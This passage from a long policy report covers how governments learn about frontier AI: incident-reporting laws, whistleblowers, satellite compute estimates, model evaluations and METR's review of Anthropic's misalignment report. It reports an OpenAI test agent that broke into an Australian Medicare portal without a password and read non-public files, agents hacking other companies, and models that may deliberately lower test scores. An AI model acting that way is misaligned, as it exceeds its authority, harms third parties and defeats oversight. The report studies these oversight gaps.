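The definition of an incident leaves a bigger gap. In California, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. If an agent breaks into a server and copies some files, that usually won't qualify as a critical safety incident. The Institute for Progress concludes that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its agents hacked other companies.

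The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to say whether internal use of a model was involved. It would also require them to send the Commerce Department periodic, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would cover models that companies never release. A developer would have to report a model that had shown, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research, even if it had not harmed anyone. According to De Mooy, the Commerce Department would then have to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

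Both were still bills in August 2026, as was the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Employees who come forward

An employee can reveal information that reporting forms don't cover, such as a test result that managers left out of a report. Officials could learn of it the same day or never, depending on whether an employee is willing to risk their career.

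SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks when they report company activities that they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or break the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous tips in November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers across the United States and apply a lower threshold for protection, covering reports of security vulnerabilities, legal violations, and dangers to public safety, public health or national security.

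Whistleblower protection is useful only if the employee knows something worth reporting, and a company can legally limit which staff see sensitive results. Officials also need enough technical skill to tell a serious warning from a workplace quarrel. Even a good tip describes one event at one company, so tips can help an analyst decide where to look but can't replace regular measurements.

### Officials and auditors inside companies

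The Institute for Progress wants to place CAISI staff inside the leading developers, where they could follow major research projects, internal deployments and how managers handle risk from day to day. They might also notice a problem that the company had not thought to report.

Unless a law gave officials stationed at an AI company a right of access, the company would still decide which meetings they attended and which records they saw. Officials who spend years at one company may also come to share its view of what counts as a risk. Moving them between companies would help, although the companies might then worry about officials revealing confidential information to rivals.

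Six companies have accepted a weaker arrangement. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors may be reluctant to embarrass a company that hires and pays them, and the government will learn little if the findings go only to the board. To address this, banking law in many countries requires a bank's auditors to alert the supervisor to serious problems, and AI auditors would need a similar duty.

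### The Medicare breach as a test

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI gave an AI agent questions about public medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password and read both public and non-public files.

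Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the portal holds national totals and no patients' medical histories or bank details. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen personal records.

Documents released by Australia's parliament show how the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates, in Australian time:

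- June 19: the agent breaks into the portal.
- August 12: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- September 10: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- September 11: staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
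- September 15: the agency confirms the weakness.
- September 19: nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The government told the public on September 24. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

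The table below shows whether each channel would have brought the news sooner. The dates assume that the time allowed starts when OpenAI recorded the breach.

| Channel | Would it have produced an earlier report? | Deadline or earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements and the June order | No, because they provide for tests of models, not reports of incidents | None |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was likely | August 27 |
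| RAISE Act | Almost certainly not, for the same reason, and it was not yet in force | August 15 |
| EU code of practice | Doubtful, because the agent was internal and the victim was outside Europe | August 17, the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly, if the breach counted as a critical safety incident | August 15 |
| Whistleblower protection | Only if an employee knew about it and chose to speak | August 12 |
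| Officials inside OpenAI | Probably, if they could see the review | August 12 |

So probably no American rule in force that summer required an earlier report. A CAISI test might have given a useful general warning by showing that the model tended to work around barriers, but it would not have revealed that an agent had entered an Australian server.

Even the FRONTIER Act would have helped only a little. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. With a 72-hour reporting deadline, the total would have fallen from 83 days to 57. And the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, so Australia would have had to wait for the US government to pass it on.

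Faster detection would have saved far more time. If the law had required OpenAI to check its agents' activity within a week of each test, and to tell the owner of any system the agents entered within 72 hours, Australia could have known by the end of June. A duty to check would also stop companies from avoiding the reporting requirement by not looking.

Australia was also slow. Its systems did not detect the intrusion, and the email then stayed with technical staff for days before senior officials heard about it. A staffed contact point for AI incidents would be a cheap improvement. The government has since promised legislation. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes an urgent review and plans for a law on AI standards, and Information Age expects a safety bill in 2027.

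Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing the laws they already have against hacking. Prosecution could make companies more careful, but it could also make them slower to report, because their lawyers would want to review each report first. American aviation regulators reduce this problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. AI laws could do the same for companies that report by the deadline, and keep the full penalties for those that hide a breach.

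### What the companies object to

Companies complain most about delay. Before the June order, they argued that mandatory testing would slow them down while Chinese rivals faced no such rule, and that it would make the government a gatekeeper for new technology (The Next Web). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after it was created (The Straits Times).

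These objections are serious when applied to a law that holds back every model until it passes a fixed list of tests, but much weaker when applied to reporting. A company can release a model on the day it files an incident report, and a duty to report break-ins doesn't go out of date when models improve. Companies have also faced delays under voluntary arrangements. In June the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to cut off its foreign users, according to the Atlantic Council.

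Companies also worry about their secrets. The Congressional Research Service expects those that join the framework to face more probing questions about how they design and train their models, and warns that storing many of these details in federal systems could attract attackers. The June order calls for confidentiality and protection against insiders, but the government can provide these only if its own security is good.

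Officials can reduce the risk by collecting less. To learn whether a model is dangerous, they need test results and a description of its safeguards, but often not its weights or training methods. Similarly, the Institute for Progress wants companies to publish technical measures of progress voluntarily, and would use the law only for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave.

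Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, because a few reports a year are cheap for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. SB 53 spares smaller companies most of the work. California's fines may be too low to matter. A company with $20 billion in revenue risks at most $1 million for a violation there, but up to $600 million under the EU's rules.

Companies have a stronger complaint about duplication. They could soon have to report the same incident separately to California, New York and the EU, each with its own deadline. SB 53 already allows California to accept a report made under a comparable federal rule, but Congress would have to create that rule.

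OpenAI's explanation for its 29-day delay raises another objection, that early reports will contain mistakes. The EU's code deals with this by letting companies report in stages. They send the basic facts first, then updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August that one of its agents appeared to have entered the portal, and sent the technical details later.

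Without such laws, officials have to bargain with one company at a time. To get the June controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council. The two sides negotiated in private, so other developers can't tell what they would have to report in the same position. A reporting law would set the same terms for Anthropic and its American competitors.

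## How can a state learn about AI projects abroad, including hidden ones?

A government can question companies at home and pass a law if they refuse to answer, but it has no such power over companies abroad, whose own governments may want their projects kept secret. Analysts studying foreign projects have to rely on what they can photograph, count, test, intercept or hear from insiders. Most of the public evidence concerns American attempts to watch China.

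### What a state wants to know about a rival

In their 2025 list of research questions, Barnett and Scher set out what the US government would need to know to measure its lead over China. They ask how good Chinese models and methods are, how many chips China can make or smuggle in, and how much money, compute and skilled staff each company has. They also ask how likely Chinese developers are to steal, buy or download an American model, and whether anyone is running a project that outsiders haven't noticed.

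An analyst needs these answers together, because a developer with few chips can partly compensate by copying from others. A developer that stole a year's worth of new methods would get almost three times as much out of every chip, at the rate of improvement that RAND, an American research organisation, reports for 2012 to 2023.

A developer can also copy a better model without breaking in, by training its own model on the better one's answers, which is called distillation. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

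The Institute for Progress wants the NSA, the CIA and the FBI to form a joint team on Chinese technology. The team would collect information on regulators, company executives, lead researchers, chip makers and the companies' computer systems. All analysts who cover Chinese technology, including those at other agencies, would see the raw reports from human sources and intercepted messages. They could then watch for early signs of dangerous projects, evasion of export controls and broken promises about safety. Wider access would help analysts connect a chip shipment with a remark by an executive, but it would also raise the risk that a leak would expose the person who passed on the remark.

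### Estimating a data center's compute from above

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives this as a main reason why large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to get from a photograph to an estimate of compute:

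1. Find the site from news reports, company statements or satellite images. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.
2. Identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans.
3. Estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. Convert this into IT power, the electricity that goes to the computers: IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.
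5. Work out which chips the owner probably has, then estimate how many the power can support: number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including each chip's share of the server and network.
6. Convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a good test of the third step. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

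The method can also be used in China, which publishes much less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Satellite images showed when each building was finished. Coloured smears left in the images by spinning fans, vapour from cooling towers and staff cars parked outside suggested when it began to operate. By August 2026, three AI buildings were running and a fourth was nearly ready.

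Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI used the four buildings' cooling equipment to estimate their capacity at 286 MW. Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use, as reported for the area. That lowers the estimate to about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW Epoch AI expects once the fourth building opens. The three working buildings account for 170 MW. Epoch AI thinks they contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which implies roughly 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. A 910C does about three quarters of the work of an H100, so the campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

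The site's substation and backup generators also support the estimate. The substation can supply 304 MW, slightly more than the 286 MW, and the generators can supply 230 MW, somewhat less.

Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Horinger, this means between 121 and 238 MW, or roughly 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents if Epoch AI is right about the chips. But satellite images can't show which chips are inside. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same power, so if the building were full of them, its computing capacity would be far above that range. An analyst who already has a good power estimate would therefore learn more from chip delivery records than from sharper satellite images.

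Cooling equipment can mislead too. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can contain tens of thousands of chips.

### Heat, permits and power records

Infrared images can show which buildings are giving off heat, and so whether a finished data center is in use. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this. A government can't count on flying drones over a rival's territory, so it would depend more on satellites there.

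American companies usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the number of buildings, the owner's name and blueprints. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, based on permits, company statements, equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. It had less information in China, but a local government notice about a completed building at Horinger helped it date the next expansion.

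Electricity records would also help reveal a data center, because it uses a lot of power day and night while most offices and shops do not. A utility in a rival country won't hand over its records, so an intelligence agency would have to get them secretly or watch power lines and plants. But many cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same steady demand, and a site with its own power plant might not appear in a utility's records.

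Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States.

### Counting the chips

Analysts can also estimate how many chips a country could have, starting from factory output. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates for China. One analyst added up shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that figure estimated how much compute China's chatbots, video generators, surveillance systems and other services need, and got 2.8 million.

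The agreement offers limited reassurance because the colleague's estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. The colleague found enough work for about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. If the share were 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and if it were 30%, 1.9 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both analysts could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

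Shortages of key components can set an upper limit on such estimates. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies still struggle to make. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. An analyst can therefore rule out a very large rise in Huawei's output without monitoring every factory.

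A company can use chips that never enter its country. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House says that Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. Someone counting data centers in China would have missed those chips. The institute estimates that the United States and its allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the United States has only about ten times as much available to use as China does. It attributes the difference to rentals, smuggling, approved sales and chips that foreign factories make for Chinese front companies.

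The institute recommends that the US Commerce Department require chip makers to identify their customers and use the information to keep a registry of AI chips. A registry would help more with tracking chips sold from now on than with locating those that smugglers have already moved.

### Staff, spies and intercepted messages

A secret project needs people, and outsiders may notice that they are missing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Barnett and Scher suggest watching for AI experts who disappear from public life or stop publishing. *The Closing Window* argues that so few researchers can advance frontier AI that a government would have trouble recruiting the best of them without being noticed.

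It is getting harder to detect a secret project by looking for researchers who have stopped publishing. Leading companies already keep much of their research to themselves, so a researcher who stops publishing may just have joined one of them. If AI does more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people.

Counting how many researchers move can correct impressions formed from a few famous cases. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

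A person inside a project can explain what the chips are for, what the managers plan and which results they keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors, and estimates that governments could start using such methods within a year. Intercepted messages can reveal much of the same information, and suppliers' messages about a large order may be easier to intercept than the project's own.

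AI may change which of these methods works best. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection easier but also flood the world with false information. Human sources would then be more valuable, because an insider could confirm which intercepted documents were real. The article also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents, so recruiting insiders may become more dangerous.

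### Testing a rival's models

A government can test an open-weight model without spying. In its first evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

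In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. The model did almost as well on widely used public tests as GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. It did much worse than GPT-5.5 on several other tests, including two whose questions are not public.

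| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs between languages, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32%, estimated from part of the test |

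To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving a task, DeepSeek's model would have about a 7% chance. CAISI gets the eight-month lag by comparing the scores of the best Chinese models with those of American models released earlier.

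CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

The next major test was Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, four days before that deadline. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of attack in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average.

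The two institutes also gave the models a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The network had no active defenders, so the chance would be lower against a well-run company. Still, defenders should pay more attention to that single success than to the average.

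The institutes could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from a single benchmark about one piece of browser software, so the estimate is much less certain than those for other models.

The gap has since changed a little. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips and American companies made distillation harder.

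All these figures compare models that companies have released. Barnett and Scher warn that a developer or the model itself might deliberately lower a test score, and that nobody knows how to prove that a model lacks an ability. A score therefore shows the minimum a rival can do, and a poor one doesn't rule out better models that the rival has kept private. Tests can still give a clue to a hidden project. If a company releases a much better model than expected from its known chips, it has found a better method, copied somebody else's work or used compute that nobody has counted.

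### Could a country hide a large AI project?

In *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an automated search of satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in one sample and missed all the smaller ones. This is a single analysis based on public material, and intelligence agencies may do better.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer could see | How easy it is to find |
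|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | A large site with extensive cooling | Difficult to conceal, though not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | Usually possible if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | Hard |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | Not feasible from outside |

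Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state is actively hiding a project, outsiders can't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger, which Huawei announced publicly, falls within that range. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about five months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, and 100,000 would take about two weeks. A hidden site of that size could therefore support significant AI development, although frontier models now use far more than 10^26 operations.

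Hidden projects become harder to find as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. A draft international agreement that MIRI researchers published in 2025 would monitor any group of chips as powerful as 16 H100s, far too few for a satellite to find.

Searching for smaller data centers also produces more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary data centers, inspectors would have 3 to 13 innocent sites to check above 10 MW, and 100 to 300 above 0.1 MW.

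New chips are much easier to track than old ones. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, three make the memory, and one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with nuclear technology, where each type of controlled equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips that were already hidden when an agreement began.

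Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for many of the rest, leaving about a million unexplained. That figure gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though most of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses.

*The Closing Window* adds that an honest government might be unable to prove that it was hiding nothing. Other countries would want to know that its military bases contained no secret data centers, but few armed forces would let a rival's inspectors look. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could train frontier models under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the site.

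### What are the chances of catching one?

Several weak methods can be fairly strong together. Suppose, using invented figures, that in any year satellites have a 30% chance of finding a secret project, human sources a 20% chance and intercepted messages a 15% chance. If these chances are independent of one another and from year to year, the chance that all three methods miss the project in one year is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 48%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 52%. Over two years, the chance that all three miss it falls to 0.48 × 0.48, or about 23%, and the chance of discovery rises to about 77%.

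This calculation assumes that the methods are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another. In practice, a state that carefully disguises a building will probably also choose its staff carefully and keep them off the telephone. If satellites miss a project, spies are then more likely to miss it too, and a project that stays hidden this year is more likely to stay hidden next year.

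Suppose instead that half of secret projects are careless and half are careful. Each year, the three methods have a 55%, 35% and 25% chance of detecting a careless project, but each has only a 5% chance of detecting a careful one. The average chances are still 30%, 20% and 15%.

| Time | Chance of discovery if every attempt is independent | Average chance if half the projects are careful | Chance for a careful project |
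|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 52% | 46% | 14% |
| Two years | 77% | 61% | 26% |
| Five years | 98% | 77% | 54% |

A government has most reason to fear the careful projects, and even after five years it would find only about half of them. Adding a fourth method with the same weakness would help little. A different kind of method, such as tracking chips from the factory, would help much more, because a project can't remove a sale from the manufacturer's books by being careful at its own site.

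Faster AI progress would also leave less time to discover a hidden project. Under the more favourable assumption, a project that needs six months to reach its goal would have a 31% chance of discovery, compared with 77% for one that needs two years.

### Checking an agreement

To rely on an agreement that limits AI development, a country needs to know that its rival has no large undeclared data centers and is following the rules at the declared ones.

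For the second task, the Institute for Progress describes devices that measure a data center's power use to infer what kind of work it is doing, and spot checks that repeat a small part of the work to see whether the owner described it truthfully. These tools are immature, and the institute counts barely 50 people in the world working on them. If governments wanted an agreement before the tools were ready, they would have to rely more on their intelligence agencies. The institute wants American agencies to start tracking where foreign rivals have large amounts of compute and how they use it, much as they track nuclear material in support of international inspectors.

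Intelligence also works better with inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit sites that look suspicious in satellite images or news reports. They could also compare buildings with their plans to find hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. With a right to inspect, a government that learned of a secret site from a spy could ask for an inspection without revealing its source.

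### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues proposed another use for intelligence. They argued that a state that saw a rival approaching a decisive lead in AI could sabotage the rival's project, for example with a cyberattack, and that no major power would race ahead if all of them knew this. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

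Barnett and Scher doubt that such a standoff would last, because it depends on each side seeing the other's progress clearly. If a state missed a hidden project, its threat would not deter anyone. If it mistook an ordinary data center for a dangerous project, it might attack and start a wider conflict.

Sabotage also requires more precise knowledge than verifying an agreement does. Inspectors can visit a site they suspect and apologise if they are wrong, but a saboteur has to know what the project is doing, how close it is to success and where its essential parts are. Satellites can find the building but can't show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to automate AI research. Barnett and Scher list it as an open question whether anyone could detect a training run by monitoring the nearby power grid.

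The strategy would also require companies to keep terrorists out of their projects while leaving security weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them. This conflicts with the Institute for Progress's position that American developers should protect their models against the most capable foreign intelligence services. If developers succeeded, they would prevent much theft, but they would also hide the progress that a rival would need to see for the standoff to remain stable.

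### Does watching a rival calm a race or feed it?

A state that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the worst and speed up. Reliable information can remove that reason to hurry and make an agreement possible. During the Cold War, the Pentagon's research agency ran a project called Vela to check that the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Because both countries benefited from some monitoring, they promised in 1972 not to interfere with each other's spy satellites when these were used to check compliance with arms agreements.

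Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts that better measurements would have this effect now. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet many Americans still say China is catching up or winning. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible".

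Qian blames selective evidence. For example, people often cite China's electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States, as a decisive advantage, even though industry uses almost two thirds of it and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Collecting more intelligence could make this selective use of evidence worse, because officials would have more figures to choose from. People have also described the measured gap between American and Chinese AI in opposite ways. After CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". A year later, with the gap at roughly eight months, a researcher told The Korea Times that the lead was "narrow and fragile".

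The Cold War example is therefore only partly encouraging. Information about Soviet tests helped because both governments had already agreed what counted as a violation. The United States has not decided how large a lead over China would be enough, so people can cite any estimate of that lead as a reason to go faster. Officials could fix this by stating in advance how large a lead, measured on which AI tests, would allow them to slow the most dangerous work. Someone who feared a hidden Chinese project could still object, but would have to say how large the project might be and what evidence would rule it out.

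Some ways of watching alarm a rival more than others. China can tolerate satellites over Horinger because they can't damage anything. If it found American software inside a developer's computers, it couldn't tell whether the software was meant to monitor the project or sabotage it. An agency that wants to calm a rival should get as much as it can from satellites, chip records and tests of released models before it breaks into anything.

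## What do independent groups contribute?

Much of what the public knows about AI development, including the size of Huawei's data centers, comes from people who work for neither a government nor an AI company. They can publish what they find, while an official who learns the same thing under a testing agreement or a security clearance often can't. They can also criticise both companies and governments, and hire specialists, including foreigners, without the delays of federal recruitment.

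Independent groups can't compel anyone to give them information. METR could examine developers' internal AI agents early in 2026 only because the companies agreed to take part. Independent groups also don't see intercepted messages or classified test results, so they may not know why a government acted as it did.

Few independent groups can protect secrets as well as an intelligence agency, and they become more valuable targets as companies share more confidential information with them. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

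### Evaluators, data analysts, expert panels and policy institutes

Outside evaluators test models and check what developers claim about them. METR (2026), a leading evaluator, argued in a June report to its supporters that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. Regular assessments can also cover models that the company only uses in-house.

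Data and trend analysts, such as Epoch AI, can check companies' claims against public material. They need little cooperation from developers, so developers can't easily shut them out, but they learn much less than METR does about what happens inside the companies.

Expert panels, such as the one behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge what the published research shows. The UN General Assembly created a similar body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. These panels are most useful to governments with few experts of their own. Their members come from many countries, so a government can't easily dismiss their findings as a rival's propaganda. But the panels are slow. The safety report came out in February 2026, months before OpenAI's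 agents broke into other companies' systems, so it doesn't cover those break-ins.

Panels can assess governments too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to examine how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The assessment did not cover military AI.

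Policy institutes turn findings into proposals. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the June executive order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the agencies has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. An NSA employee would find it hard to make that criticism publicly.

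### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One chapter covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. The chapter includes a review by Claude, the company's own model.

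Anthropic also asked METR for a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They based their review only on the internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made minor changes but kept all its conclusions.

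The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models trustworthy. An argument from limited ability gets weaker with each new model, especially at the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic soon afterwards.

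Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed, which makes its reassurance much less informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in ten is dangerous and that a company's methods give 90% of safe models a low-risk verdict. If the methods also give that verdict to 60% of dangerous models, a low-risk verdict lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 7%. If they give it to just 5% of dangerous models, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

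The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Readers can't see those examples, so they can't judge how serious the weaknesses are or whether Anthropic has fixed them. They have to trust METR's judgement, and METR had to trust Anthropic's description of its own systems. It helps that Anthropic let through an embarrassing finding it could have vetoed. But readers might never hear of reviews that companies vetoed, so the published ones could make companies seem more accepting of criticism than they are.

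### What more access changed

In its other reviews of Anthropic, METR could use more than the company's own report. In May it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

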